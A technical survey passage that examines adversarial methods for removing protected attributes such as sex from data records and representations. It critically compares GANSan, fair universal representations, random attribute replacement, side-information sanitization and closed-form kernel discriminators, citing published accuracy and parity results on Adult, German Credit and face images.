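Aïvodji and colleagues tested four uses, which differ in whether the training records, the test records and the decisions are altered. These are the results for gradient boosting on Adult at α = 0.9875:

| Use | The model trains on | The model is tested on | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | Original records and incomes | Original records and incomes | 86.3% | 0.171 |
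| 1. Alter everything | Altered records and incomes | Altered records and incomes | 96.5% | 0.045 |
| 2. Keep the true incomes | Altered records, original incomes | Altered records, original incomes | 91.2% | 0.053 |
| 3. Build a fair model for unaltered records | Altered records and incomes | Original records and incomes | 72.4% | 0.111 |
| 4. Let people alter their own records | Original records and incomes | Altered records, original incomes | 83.1% | 0.035 |

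In the first use, the 86.3% and 96.5% figures measure success at different tasks, so the rise isn't a gain. The sanitizer had rewritten the incomes that the model was supposed to predict, changing 7.56% of them overall and 11.44% of women's. If a sanitizer gave everybody a low income, a model could predict "income" with 100% accuracy.

The journal version shows the same effect more clearly with the "relationship" column. Gradient boosting predicted this column with 74.7% accuracy on the original data and 98.3% after the sanitizer changed 24.9% of its values. The sanitizer had made the columns more consistent with one another but not more accurate. The new predictions could have matched people's true relationships at most 77% of the time.

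Consistency can even make a biased decision look deserved. In a simulation in the journal version, candidates received three marks, drawn around an average of 15. One group needed a mean mark of 15 to succeed and the other needed 15.7. The sanitizer kept the decisions but changed the first mark, so that the marks appeared to justify the decisions. A candidate from the second group who failed with a mean of 15.3 could then have marks that seemed to explain the failure. In that run, group membership was no better hidden than before. When Aïvodji and colleagues pushed the training further, the protection tripled and the sanitizer altered every column.

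The second use measures accuracy against the true incomes, but accuracy still rises to 91.2%, which Aïvodji and colleagues call somewhat surprising. This is probably because the sanitizer receives each test person's income as an input and can carry hints about it into the other columns. A lender predicting whether an applicant will repay doesn't know the outcome in advance. The journal version notes that the sanitizer can work without the decision, here income, but its tests include it. Including it also makes the comparison with earlier systems unfair, because the paper sets GANSan's 91% against 82.5% for Edwards and Storkey's system, which had to predict income without receiving it.

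Keeping the true incomes also brings back some leakage. An attacker can reach a BER of 0.40 from income alone, so a published table that includes the true incomes is less safe than the fully altered version's BER of 0.465 suggests. In the second use, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identified rose from 0.083 to 0.147.

In the third use, an organisation trains its model on altered data but applies it to the original records. This is meant for cases where altering a real person's record would be unacceptable. The model was 72.4% accurate, below the 75% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone, and the other two classifiers also fell below 75%. The altered columns relate to the altered incomes in ways that don't hold in the original data. FairGAN, a 2018 system that generates invented records instead of rewriting real ones, reached 82% accuracy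 in this use, with a parity gap of about 0.05.

### Sanitizing one's own record

In the fourth use, people sanitize their own records. Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company that offers job applicants a tool for removing racial correlations from their data before they apply. Applicants run the tool on their own devices, so the company never receives the original records, and it keeps its existing model unchanged.

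On Adult, this cut the parity gap for gradient boosting from 0.171 to 0.035 and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the company's model, which the applicant can't choose. The drop was about seven points for the neural network and more than eleven for the support vector machine. The difference between male and female high earners also grew, from 0.083 to 0.151 for gradient boosting.

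These tests again gave the sanitizer the true income. In hiring, this would mean asking applicants to enter whether they will get the job. A usable tool would have to work without that input, and its results could be worse.

The altered records also contain false statements. Aïvodji and colleagues print the most heavily altered record from two of their ten test rounds:

| | First person, original | First person, altered | Second person, original | Second person, altered |
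|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 | 49.58 | 29 | 49.01 |
| Education | Doctorate | Bachelor's degree | High school | Doctorate |
| Education as a number | 16 | 9.4 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Marital status | Divorced | Married | Married, spouse absent | Married |
| Race | Black | White | Asian or Pacific Islander | Black |
| Country of birth | Jamaica | Peru | India | Thailand |

The second record is inconsistent because it lists a doctorate but has an education number below 9, the value for high school. These are extreme cases, and the least altered record kept all its categories.

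A few such errors may do little harm in a table for statistical research, but in a job application, a changed qualification is a false claim about a particular person. The first applicant could lose a post they are qualified for, and the second could get one they can't do or be accused of lying. If the employer asks for certificates, it will see the true qualification and whatever that reveals about the applicant's group. The tool could leave qualifications untouched, but they could then still serve as proxies for the protected attribute. Because of the noise, an applicant could also run the tool repeatedly and submit the most flattering version.

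Fair Mapping, the newer system, removes one obstacle because it doesn't require a new applicant's group as input. It rewrites the records of disadvantaged groups to resemble those of the advantaged group, but it can still falsify facts. Gambs gives the example of a traffic ticket being changed into a heinous crime, which would be unacceptable when predicting reoffending.

Altering one's own data is easier to defend when nobody reads the individual values as claims, as with readings from a phone's motion sensors. Boutet, Frindel and colleagues (2020), in *DYSAN*, applied GANSan's hiding term and separate reconstruction losses to these readings. A fitness app needs them to recognise activities such as walking and running, but they also reveal the user's gender. The phone stores several sanitizers with different weights and selects the one that best suits the incoming data. Accuracy at inferring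 gender fell from 98% to 57%, while accuracy at recognising activities fell only from 95% to 92%. DYSAN's training includes a network that predicts the activity, so it keeps the data useful for a task that its designers chose in advance.

### When only some people take part

If the tool is optional, the choice to use it can reveal the protected attribute. Suppose every woman alters her record and no man does. An attacker then only needs to tell altered records from original ones, which can be very easy because real ages in the Adult data are whole numbers, while altered ages can be fractional, such as 49.58.

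Rounding would remove that clue but probably not all the others. Gambs trained an ordinary autoencoder to copy men's records from Adult without hiding anything. Even when the copies had a fidelity of 0.998, a classifier could tell them from the originals with a BER of 0.244 or less.

The journal version tested tables in which a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a group had kept their original records. Leakage increased with the share of original records, and attackers easily identified people's sex when one whole group had altered its records and the other had not. According to Gambs, the attribute stayed hidden as long as both groups took part and at least half of all records were altered. An individual applicant can't control whether enough others in both groups alter their records. An employer could avoid the problem by passing every application through the tool, but applicants could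 not then refuse a false qualification.

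## Setting a fixed limit on distortion: fair universal representations

GANSan's users can't set the amount of distortion directly, so they have to try several values of α and measure the result. In *Learning Generative Adversarial Representations under Fairness and Censoring Constraints* (2019), Liao, Huang and colleagues let the owner of the table set a limit, D, on the average distortion. Training then searches for the altered table that leaks the least about the protected attribute within that limit. The 2022 revision of the paper calls the result a fair universal representation, "universal" because nobody has to decide in advance what the data will be used to predict.

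### The limit and the penalty

The design is a minimax problem, like Edwards and Storkey's, but the distortion is now a condition instead of a term in the loss:

min over autoencoders, max over discriminators, of −(discriminator's average loss)

subject to: average distortion ≤ D

Gradient training can't enforce a condition directly. Liao and colleagues therefore use the penalty method, which adds a cost for exceeding the limit:

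autoencoder loss = −(discriminator's loss) + ρ × (max{0, distortion − D})²

The second term penalizes distortion above D. While the distortion is below D, the term is zero and the autoencoder is trained only to hide the protected attribute. Above D, this penalty rises with the square of the excess.

The weight ρ increases during training because a squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit. Suppose that, near the limit, each extra unit of distortion lowers the first term by 0.1. The total loss is then lowest when distortion exceeds the limit by 0.1/(2ρ), which is 0.05 when ρ is 1 and 0.0005 when ρ is 100. For convex problems, raising ρ leads to the exact solution. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so the owner should still measure the distortion of the finished table.

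The formula in the appendix of the revision is the one to implement. The main text omits the minus sign, so its version would train the autoencoder to make the discriminator's task easier.

The limit applies to the average distortion, so individual records can be distorted by much more. The autoencoder could distort 1% of records by a hundred times the limit and leave the rest unchanged.

### How the discriminator's loss decides what is hidden

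The minimax problem can use different losses for the discriminator, and the choice of loss determines which kind of leakage the autoencoder reduces. For each loss, Liao and colleagues derive the optimal discriminator.

| Discriminator's loss | What the best discriminator outputs | What the autoencoder minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss: 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | The likelier group | The best attacker's accuracy |
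| Log-loss (cross-entropy) | The true probability of each group | Mutual information |
| Squared error | The average value of S among people with the same altered record | How precisely anyone can estimate S |

The second row follows because an ideal discriminator's log-loss is H(S) − I(S; T), as in Fair Adversarial Networks. The autoencoder can't change H(S), so it can raise the discriminator's loss only by lowering the mutual information I(S; T). If I(S; T) reaches zero, the parity gap of every model that uses only the altered table is also zero.

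Liao and colleagues state that the 0–1 loss also leads towards parity as the distortion limit rises. The earlier example with two cells and a 10% minority is a counterexample. Attackers there already do no better than always guessing the majority group, so under the 0–1 loss the autoencoder would gain nothing from further changes, even though the table still leaks information about the protected attribute.

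Squared error suits a numerical attribute such as age in years, which Čevora did not test, but it can also miss information about the attribute that remains in the altered records. For example, one group of altered records might belong only to 50-year-olds, and another half to 20-year-olds and half to 80-year-olds. The average age is 50 in both groups, so the best discriminator predicts 50 for everybody, and training does not push the autoencoder to mix the two groups.

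A tunable family called α-loss connects the first two rows of the table. If p is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true group, then

α-loss = α/(α − 1) × (1 − p^(1 − 1/α))

This approaches the log-loss, −ln p, as α approaches 1, and 1 − p as α goes to infinity. Liao and colleagues used log-loss in their experiments and left to later work the question of whether other values of α help when one group is much larger than the other.

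If the prediction task is known, changing the discriminator's input can also change which definition of fairness the model is trained to meet. A discriminator that receives only the model's predictions pushes the model towards a zero parity gap. If it also receives the true outcomes, it pushes the model towards equal error rates across groups. A universal table can't be trained for equal error rates in this way because nobody has chosen an outcome yet.

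### One column, altered in different ways

*Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017), the forerunner of this system, solved some simple cases exactly. Suppose a table has one column and two groups of equal size. The values are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +1 in one group and −1 in the other. The best attacker guesses the group from the sign of the value and is right 84.1% of the time.

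If the autoencoder may only add something unrelated to the record, the best choice is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance D. The best attacker's accuracy is then

Φ(1/√(1 + D))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This falls slowly, to 71.8% at D = 2 and 69.1% at D = 3.

Other kinds of change do far better. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the altered and original values within each group, which roughly indicates how much an analyst could still learn about individuals.

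| Change to the column | Average distortion | Best attacker's accuracy | Correlation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.1% | 1 |
| Subtract the group's own mean | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Add noise with variance 2, then halve the result | 1 | 71.8% | 0.58 |
| Add noise with variance 2 | 2 | 71.8% | 0.58 |
| Write 0 for everyone | 2 | 50% | None |
| Add noise with variance 3 | 3 | 69.1% | 0.50 |

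Subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same distribution, so the result doesn't reveal which group a person belongs to, and everyone keeps their position within their own group. Like GANSan, this method requires knowing each person's group. Huang and colleagues showed that when an autoencoder may only shift the two groups, and the groups are equally large, it should move each by √D towards the other. A distortion of D = 0.25 then lowers the attacker's accuracy to 69.1%, while independent noise needs twelve times as much distortion to do the same.

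A curve of leakage against distortion therefore depends as much on the changes the system is allowed to make as on the data. If a system's curve is poor, the attribute may be hard to remove, or the system may be unable to make the right kind of change.

The table also shows that squared error is a poor measure of usefulness. Halving the noisy values cuts the distortion from 2 to 1 but makes no difference to an analyst or an attacker, since either could double them again. Replacing every value with 0 destroys the column, yet it gives the same distortion as adding noise with variance 2, and less than adding noise with variance 3. Squared error therefore penalises collapse too little, a problem that also arose in practice with GANSan. A limit prevents collapse only if it is below the distortion of a constant table, which is 2 here because the column's overall variance is 2.

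### A limit compared with a weight

A weight such as Čevora's c sets how much distortion the autoencoder should accept for a given reduction in leakage, while D sets a fixed limit on distortion. The two approaches can produce different tables even if the owner tries every possible weight.

Suppose the autoencoder in the one-column example can either add noise or write 0 for everyone, and training minimises distortion + c × (best attacker's accuracy). Leaving the column unchanged gives a loss of 0.841c, and writing 0 gives 2 + 0.5c. Adding noise is never the best choice, so the autoencoder leaves the column unchanged until c reaches about 5.9 and writes 0 for everyone above that. Limiting distortion to D = 1 instead rules out writing 0, so the autoencoder adds noise with variance 1, which reduces the best attacker's accuracy to 76%.

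The owner can't tell from the distortion limit D how much protection it will give, so they still have to try several values to reach a required level of leakage.

When the groups differ in size, moving both to the overall average merges them with the least average distortion, but the smaller group moves further. With 67.5% men and 32.5% women, as in the Adult data, and the same means as before, men's values would shift by 0.65 and women's by 1.35. The average distortion would be only 0.88, but women's records would become about twice as inaccurate as men's, or more than four times as inaccurate in squared error.

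### Which columns receive noise

With several columns, the autoencoder also has to decide where to spend the budget. Liao and colleagues solved this for normally distributed columns that are independent of one another within each group. Column i has a mean of +μᵢ in one group and −μᵢ in the other, and a variance of σᵢ² in both. If the autoencoder may only add independent normal noise, and the distortion is summed over the columns, the best variance for the noise in column i is

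max{0, w × |μᵢ| − σᵢ²}

where w is the same for all columns and is set so that the noise variances add up to D.

A column whose group means are far apart gets more noise because it reveals more about the protected attribute. A column that varies widely within each group may get none, since that variation already obscures the difference between the groups.

For example, suppose two columns each have a variance of 1, and the group means are ±1 in the first and ±0.5 in the second. If the groups are equally large and no noise is added, an attacker who uses both columns guesses the group correctly 86.8% of the time.

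| Limit D | w | Noise variance, first column | Noise variance, second column | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 0 | 0 | 86.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 80.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73.0% |

The whole budget goes to the first column until D reaches 1, and only then does the second start to receive noise.

The theorem doesn't cover columns that reveal the attribute only in combination, because it assumes that columns are independent within each group. In the imaginary firm with two sites, men and women have the same averages for site and for working hours, so the formula would add no noise to either column.

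Liao and colleagues used the theorem to check whether adversarial training finds the best solution. They generated 20,000 training records with 32 columns and trained a network to choose a shift and a noise level for each column. An attacker who knew the true distributions scored within about 0.7 percentage points of the theoretical optimum. Training therefore works well for simple data and simple changes. But the network could only shift columns and add noise, so the test doesn't show whether training would find a change as effective as subtracting each group's mean.

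### Hiding sex in the Adult data

For the Adult data, Liao and colleagues used a network that takes each record, along with an equally long list of random numbers, and outputs an altered record. It serves the same purpose as an autoencoder, though it isn't strictly one because it has no narrow layer to compress the record.

Attackers identified sex with about 85% accuracy on the original records. As the distortion limit rose, their accuracy fell to 66%, the share of the more common sex in the test records, while accuracy at predicting income fell only from 84.5% to about 82%.

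Closing the parity gap reduced accuracy on income further, to about 79% by the time the gap was near zero. Always predicting a low income would be right about 75% of the time, so the model had lost more than half of its advantage over a constant guess. Income predictions still differed noticeably between men and women when the attackers' accuracy had already fallen to the majority rate, so the representation still leaked information about sex that the attackers had not detected.

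Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from not choosing a task in advance. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, a network trained to predict income on Adult was 83.4% accurate with a parity gap of 0.032. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only approximate.

The discriminator was also small, with hidden layers of ten and five units. A larger one might have detected information about the protected attribute that this one missed, and the autoencoder would then have had to distort the records more.

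Predicting income is only one possible use of the Adult data, so Liao and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces is a better test of universality. They hid sex and then used the same altered pictures for two other tasks. Accuracy at identifying sex fell from 94% to 62%. Always guessing the more common sex would have been right 54.6% of the time, so the pictures still revealed something about sex. The pictures remained useful for both other tasks. Accuracy at identifying one of four ethnic groups fell by about a seventh, to just over 74%, and the average error in estimating age rose from 7.2 to 8.7 years.

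### Hiding two attributes together

Hiding two attributes separately isn't enough to hide their combination. Suppose a company has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the altered table marks Black women and white men with a 1 and everyone else with a 0. Half of each sex and half of each race have a 1, so the mark reveals neither sex nor race. But a manager who promoted only people with a 0 would exclude every Black woman.

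A discriminator that predicts the combination would detect this. If the table is independent of the combination, it must also be independent of each attribute in it, so one discriminator is enough for the combination and the individual attributes. But the number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute. Ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and many of them would contain too few people to learn from.

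Liao and colleagues tested the approach on Adult with sex and the "relationship" column, which has six values. The discriminator therefore had twelve combinations to choose from, although the test records contained no female husbands and only two male wives. With income accuracy above 79%, the attackers scored as follows:

| Attribute | Attackers' accuracy | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 66% | 66% |
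| Relationship | 45% | 40% |
| Both together | 41% | 40% |

Liao and colleagues describe all three results as equivalent to guessing, but the attackers on relationship were five points above the majority rate.

For attributes with more than two values, the parity gap here is the largest difference between any two groups. On the original records, the gap was 0.2 for sex and 0.438 for relationship. On the altered records, it fell to about 0.05 and 0.15, with accuracy in predicting income at 94% of its original level. At any given accuracy on income, the gap between men and women was about 25% larger when both attributes were protected than when only sex was.

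### Replacing the attribute with a random one

In the test on photographs, a higher distortion limit sometimes changed a face into one of the opposite sex. Liao and colleagues regard this as hiding sex completely, but if every face changed this way, an attacker could recover each person's sex by reversing the guess.

Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, traced the problem to the autoencoder's loss. They generated points from two groups and trained networks to hide which group each point came from, again under a distortion limit. When the loss rewarded wrong predictions by the discriminator, each group moved across the boundary as a cluster, and the two remained easy to tell apart. When the loss rewarded uncertain predictions, measured by their entropy, the points gathered near the boundary.

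Martinsson and colleagues then added a second network, which gives each record a new, randomly chosen value of the attribute. For example, the first network removes the traces of a smile from a photograph, and the second makes the person smile or not at random. New attackers, trained on the altered photographs, tried to work out who had originally been smiling:

| Distortion limit | Random replacement only | Removal only | Removal, then replacement |
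|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| 0.01 | 91.5% | 89.8% | 83.2% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 69.2% | 54.1% |

Replacement works poorly by itself because the network can leave a picture unchanged whenever the random value matches the real one. An attacker who can recognise edited pictures then knows which values are real. GANSan has the same weakness when only some people alter their records. Removing the original smile first ensures every smile in the output is artificial.

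The first row also shows that a tight limit can make the procedure almost useless. At a limit of 0.001, attackers were right nearly nine times out of ten with every method Martinsson and colleagues used.

In the one-column example, replacement would mean subtracting each group's mean and then adding +1 or −1 at random. Half the values return to where they started and the other half move by 2, so the mean squared error is 2. The new column contains no information about the group and has the same overall distribution as before. Within each group, the correlation between the original and new values is 0.71. Replacing every value with 0 would give the same mean squared error.

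Martinsson and colleagues tested their method only on images of faces and synthetic data points. In a table of personal records, it would fill in details such as "husband" or "wife" at random. The records would look realistic, but many would be false.

### Attackers with information of their own

So far, the attacker has had only the altered table. *Minimax Data Sanitization with Distortion Constraint and Adversarial Inference* (Moatazedian, Yakimenka and colleagues, July 2025) studies attackers who also hold side information, meaning other data related to the records. The method is designed to hide the data themselves, not a protected attribute, from unauthorised people. An authorised recipient and two attackers all receive the same altered data, and each holds different side information. The system maximises the error of the more successful attacker while keeping the recipient's error within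 D.

For normally distributed data, the best solution has a simple form. Let V be the squared error that someone would make using only their side information. Then, for any D up to the recipient's V,

1/(attacker's error) = 1/D − 1/(recipient's V) + 1/(attacker's V)

The protection comes entirely from the recipient having better side information than the attacker. If the attacker's side information is as good, the last two terms cancel and the attacker's error equals the recipient's.

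In the test, the data had a variance of 16. The recipient's V was about 5.69, and the attackers' were 15.81 and 9.24. The formula gives these errors:

| Recipient's error | First attacker's error | Second attacker's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 5.69 | 15.8 | 9.2 |

In the last row, the altered data contain no information, so everyone relies on what they already have. When the recipient needs an accurate copy, as in the first row, the attackers get one that is nearly as accurate.

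Moatazedian and colleagues trained small networks to find these solutions and enforced the limit with a different penalty, proportional to |distortion − D|. They reasoned that extra distortion can't help the attackers, so the penalty applies below the limit as well as above it. For attribute removal, this would distort the data needlessly whenever the limit is higher than necessary. In the one-column example, subtracting each group's mean hides everything at a distortion of 1, but with a limit of 2 the symmetric penalty would push the autoencoder to distort the column further.

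In experiments that used only synthetic data, the trained networks came close to the theoretical curves, but Moatazedian and colleagues selected the results in a way that favoured this outcome. They tested 30 distortion limits in increasing order. At each limit, they repeated the training until they had 15 runs in which the attackers did worse than at the previous limit, and reported the median of those runs. The published curve therefore had to rise, however often training failed.

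Side information can reveal protected attributes too. Suppose the firm with two sites publishes a table that lists working hours but not the site. Nobody can infer sex from the table alone, since half the women and half the men work part-time, but a colleague who knows where each person works can deduce everyone's sex. A discriminator given the site as an extra input would detect this leak during training, and the autoencoder would learn to scramble the hours. The owner can train against such an attacker only by anticipating what the attacker might know and obtaining matching records.

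## Computing the discriminator's best response instead of training it

Proofs about adversarial removal usually assume a discriminator that has already learned everything it can. *FairITR* (2026), for instance, shows that against such a discriminator, with both groups weighted equally, the encoder minimises

2 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' codes) − ln 4

The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical, so at the lowest possible loss the code contains no information about the protected attribute.

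Alternating updates train the encoder against a discriminator that has not reached its best response, and the difference in accuracy can be large. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, trained an encoder to hide whether a photograph showed an army base. When training ended, the discriminator was right 51% of the time, against 50% by chance. A new classifier trained on the final encoder's output was right 84% of the time.

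Čevora's answer to this problem, the estimate D̂, is a trade secret. A published alternative replaces the neural discriminator with a model simple enough that a formula gives its best response.

### A discriminator with a formula

Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, use kernel ridge regression, which guesses a person's protected attribute from the people whose codes resemble theirs. A kernel converts the distance between two codes into a similarity between 0 and 1:

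similarity = exp(−distance²/2)

The discriminator's guess is a constant plus a weighted sum of the person's similarities to all n people in the data. The best weights minimise the mean squared error plus γ times the sum of the squared weights, a penalty that discourages fitting noise.

Let s be the column of protected values with their average subtracted, and K the n × n table of similarities with its row and column averages subtracted. The lowest error, including the penalty, is

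J = (1/n) × [sᵀs − sᵀK(K² + nγI)⁻¹Ks]

where I is the identity matrix. The first part is the variance of S, which is the error from guessing the average for everyone. The second part is the improvement that the codes make possible.

In the imaginary firm with two sites, a regression with the kernel can predict sex, while a linear regression cannot. Site, working hours and sex are each coded as −1 or 1. Neither site nor hours is correlated with sex, so the linear regression has an error of 1, the full variance. With the kernel, a woman's similarity is 1 to women with the same site and hours, 0.018 to the other women, who differ in both, and 0.135 to each of the two groups of men, who differ in one. Adding an employee's similarities to the two groups of women and subtracting those to the two groups of men gives 0.75 for every woman and −0.75 for every man. With 100 employees and γ = 0.0001,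 the value in the paper, J is about 0.00003.

The system, OptNet-ARL, trains only the encoder, which is still a neural network. Its loss is

(1 − λ) × J(outcome) − λ × J(S)

where J(outcome) is the same formula applied to whatever the analyst wants to predict, and λ runs from 0 to 1. (A simplified version later in the paper exchanges λ and 1 − λ, which would reverse the setting's meaning in a program based on it.)

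The method differentiates J with respect to each code and backpropagates the gradient to the encoder's weights. Every step therefore uses a fully fitted discriminator. In the earlier 20-column example, lowering the men's value to 0.5 easily defeated the current discriminator. Here the same change would not help, because 0.5 and −1 are still easy to tell apart and J would stay near zero.

The formula works equally well on rebuilt records. To produce an altered table, one could compute J(S) from the decoder's output and replace J(outcome) with the distortion. Sadeghi and colleagues did something similar with synthetic points, using the original record as the outcome.

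### Memory and time

The matrix K has n² entries, where n is the number of records. For the 45,222 complete records in Adult, that is about two billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The matrix calculation takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of records makes it take eight times as long, and training would repeat the calculation at every step.

OptNet-ARL therefore computes J on batches of b records, which takes arithmetic proportional to b³ per batch. With batches of 100, a full pass through Adult takes about 200,000 times less arithmetic than a single calculation on the whole table. The best response is then exact only for the batch. In a test on synthetic two-dimensional points, all batch sizes above 25 gave nearly the same results, but real tables contain rarer patterns. Only about one in 200 Adult records describes someone who works in private household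 service, so many batches of 100 contain none, and J can hardly reflect how strongly that job reveals sex.

### The version with a computable global optimum

OptNet-ARL computes the discriminator's optimum exactly, but gradient training may still leave the encoder at a poor solution. An earlier system, SARL, removes that uncertainty too. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, build the encoder from similarities between records and use plain linear regression for both the predictor and the discriminator. The resulting loss is neither convex nor differentiable, yet its global optimum follows from one matrix:

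B = Lᵀ[λssᵀ − (1 − λ)yyᵀ]L

Here y is the mean-centered outcome, and the columns of L are orthonormal and span K. Each eigenvector of B is a direction in the data. Its eigenvalue is λ times the direction's usefulness for predicting S, minus (1 − λ) times its usefulness for predicting the outcome. The best encoder keeps only the directions with negative eigenvalues. For a binary outcome, at most one eigenvalue is negative, so the code contains at most one number.

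SARL needs the whole matrix K at once, so its running time grows with n³ unless the user approximates K from a sample. Its discriminator, a linear regression, is also weak. For example, if every man has the code 0, half the women have −1 and the other half have 1, the average code is 0 for both sexes. Linear regression then can't predict sex from the code, but the rule "woman unless the code is 0" is always right.

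### Results on Adult and German Credit

The 2021 paper compares both systems against alternating updates, a variant that takes an extra gradient step to steady training, and three older methods: LFR, which uses clusters; AEVB, an autoencoder trained without regard to the protected attribute; and VFAE, an autoencoder that matches the groups' codes statistically. Figures with a ± are medians and standard deviations over five runs. The majority rate is 67.4% for sex and about 81% for age.

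| Method | Income accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on sex | Credit accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 85.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| LFR | 82.3% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| AEVB | 81.9% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| VFAE | 81.3% | 67.0% | 72.7% | 79.7% |
| SARL | 84.1% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Alternating updates | 83.61 ± 0.38% | 67.08 ± 0.48% | 76.53 ± 1.07% | 87.13 ± 5.70% |
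| Alternating, extra step | 83.66 ± 0.26% | 66.98 ± 0.49% | 75.60 ± 1.68% | 86.80 ± 4.05% |
| OptNet-ARL | 83.81 ± 0.23% | 67.38 ± 0.00% | 76.67 ± 2.21% | 80.13 ± 1.48% |

(The paper's text also mentions an income accuracy of 83.86%, which does not appear in its table.)

For OptNet-ARL and the alternating systems, the attacker on Adult was a neural network with layers of only four and two units, and on German Credit it was logistic regression. The other rows repeat figures from the 2019 paper, which used a two-layer network with 64 units as the attacker, so the two sets of rows are not strictly comparable.

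On Adult, OptNet-ARL predicts income 0.2 points more accurately than alternating updates, which is less than the variation between runs. It appears to hide sex better because the leakage measure counts any difference between the attacker's accuracy and the majority rate, even when the attacker did worse than always guessing the majority sex.

The standard deviation may be 0.00 because OptNet-ARL's code for Adult has only two possible values. The code is a single number, and the paper scales every code to length 1, which, taken literally, leaves only 1 and −1. These would roughly mean "predicted high earner" and "predicted low earner". Men are the majority in both groups, so an attacker judged on accuracy does best by always guessing "man", which scores exactly the majority rate in every run. An ordinary income classifier would pass the same test. The paper doesn't report a parity gap, but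 in Zhao and Gordon's experiment a network with the same income accuracy, 83.8%, had a gap of 0.113.

Sadeghi and colleagues give the correlation between income and sex in the Adult dataset as 0.03 and conclude that hiding sex should barely reduce accuracy in predicting income. But the rates of high earnings among men and women imply a correlation of about 0.22.

The German Credit results favour the formula more clearly. In the typical run with alternating updates, attackers were as accurate as on the original data, so the training hid nothing. But the 2019 paper lists 80.2% for an alternating system of the same type, so the settings may have caused the failure.

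Experiments on celebrity photographs give better evidence of stability. When the task was to recognise high cheekbones while hiding smiles, a correlated attribute, the results of alternating updates varied widely between runs and covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs. OptNet-ARL was more consistent and needed two runs instead of five to produce a reliable encoder. Every method succeeded at recognising smiles while hiding gender, which is nearly unrelated to smiling.

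### Attackers outside the class

An exact optimum is the best result within one class of functions. With unlimited data and no penalty, the kernel used here could detect any dependence between code and attribute, but its fixed width and the penalty prevent it from detecting fine patterns. Suppose the code is a number between −1 and 1, and that range is divided into a hundred narrow bands, alternately containing women and men. At the kernel's scale, everyone's neighbours are half women and half men, so J is close to its maximum, but a decision tree with enough records could learn the bands and classify everyone correctly.

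Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found a practical version of this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, working with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They used kernels to remove information about whether a word is associated with men or women, which classifiers could recover with over 99% accuracy before removal. After removal with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel with the same settings averaged 59%. With different settings it reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used.

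Some of that leakage may come from other parts of the method. Ravfogel and colleagues removed only one direction in the kernel's feature space and needed a second network to map the result back to ordinary word vectors. An encoder trained directly on J has neither weakness, so it might do better against unfamiliar attackers.

Still, the difficulty is general. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that removing everything linear in a kernel's feature space stops only attackers that are linear in that space. Protecting against any further transformation of the output is a nested problem with no closed-form solution. Their system approaches this problem in many small steps, using a kernel measure of dependence instead of a trained discriminator.

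### Why maximising error is unsafe

A second group of remedies keeps the neural discriminator but changes the encoder's objective. Many systems reward the encoder when the discriminator is wrong. For an attribute with two values, a discriminator that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right, because anyone can reverse its answers. Reversing them also turns a balanced error rate of 0.9 into 0.1. The same symmetry applies to decisions. According to *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), the largest parity gap comes from a model that predicts either S or its opposite as accurately as possible.

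Let q be the probability that the discriminator assigns to a person's true group. The table gives the slope of several encoder losses with respect to the discriminator's raw score for that group. Training the encoder lowers q when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

| Encoder's loss | Formula | q = 0.99 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | ln q | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
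| Inverted labels | −ln(1 − q) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Flipped prediction | −ln min{q, 1 − q} | 0.99 | Jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.99 |
| Uniform target | −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Maximum entropy | q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The first two losses keep lowering q after it has fallen below 0.5. The likelihood loss, which Edwards and Storkey used, has its largest gradient when the discriminator already gives the wrong group a high probability. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) explains that inverted labels work when one group stays fixed and the other moves to match it. If both groups move, as they usually do in attribute removal, the discriminator "can simply flip the sign of its prediction", and training oscillates.

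Pittaluga and colleagues therefore used the third loss, which uses the opposite of the discriminator's current prediction as the target. The encoder then reduces the discriminator's confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. New classifiers identified army bases with 65.3% accuracy, down from 84.3% with inverted labels. In a second test with airport terminals, accuracy was 73.5%, down from 84.5%. The discriminator's accuracy during training had been near 50% in all four cases, so it did not reveal these differences.

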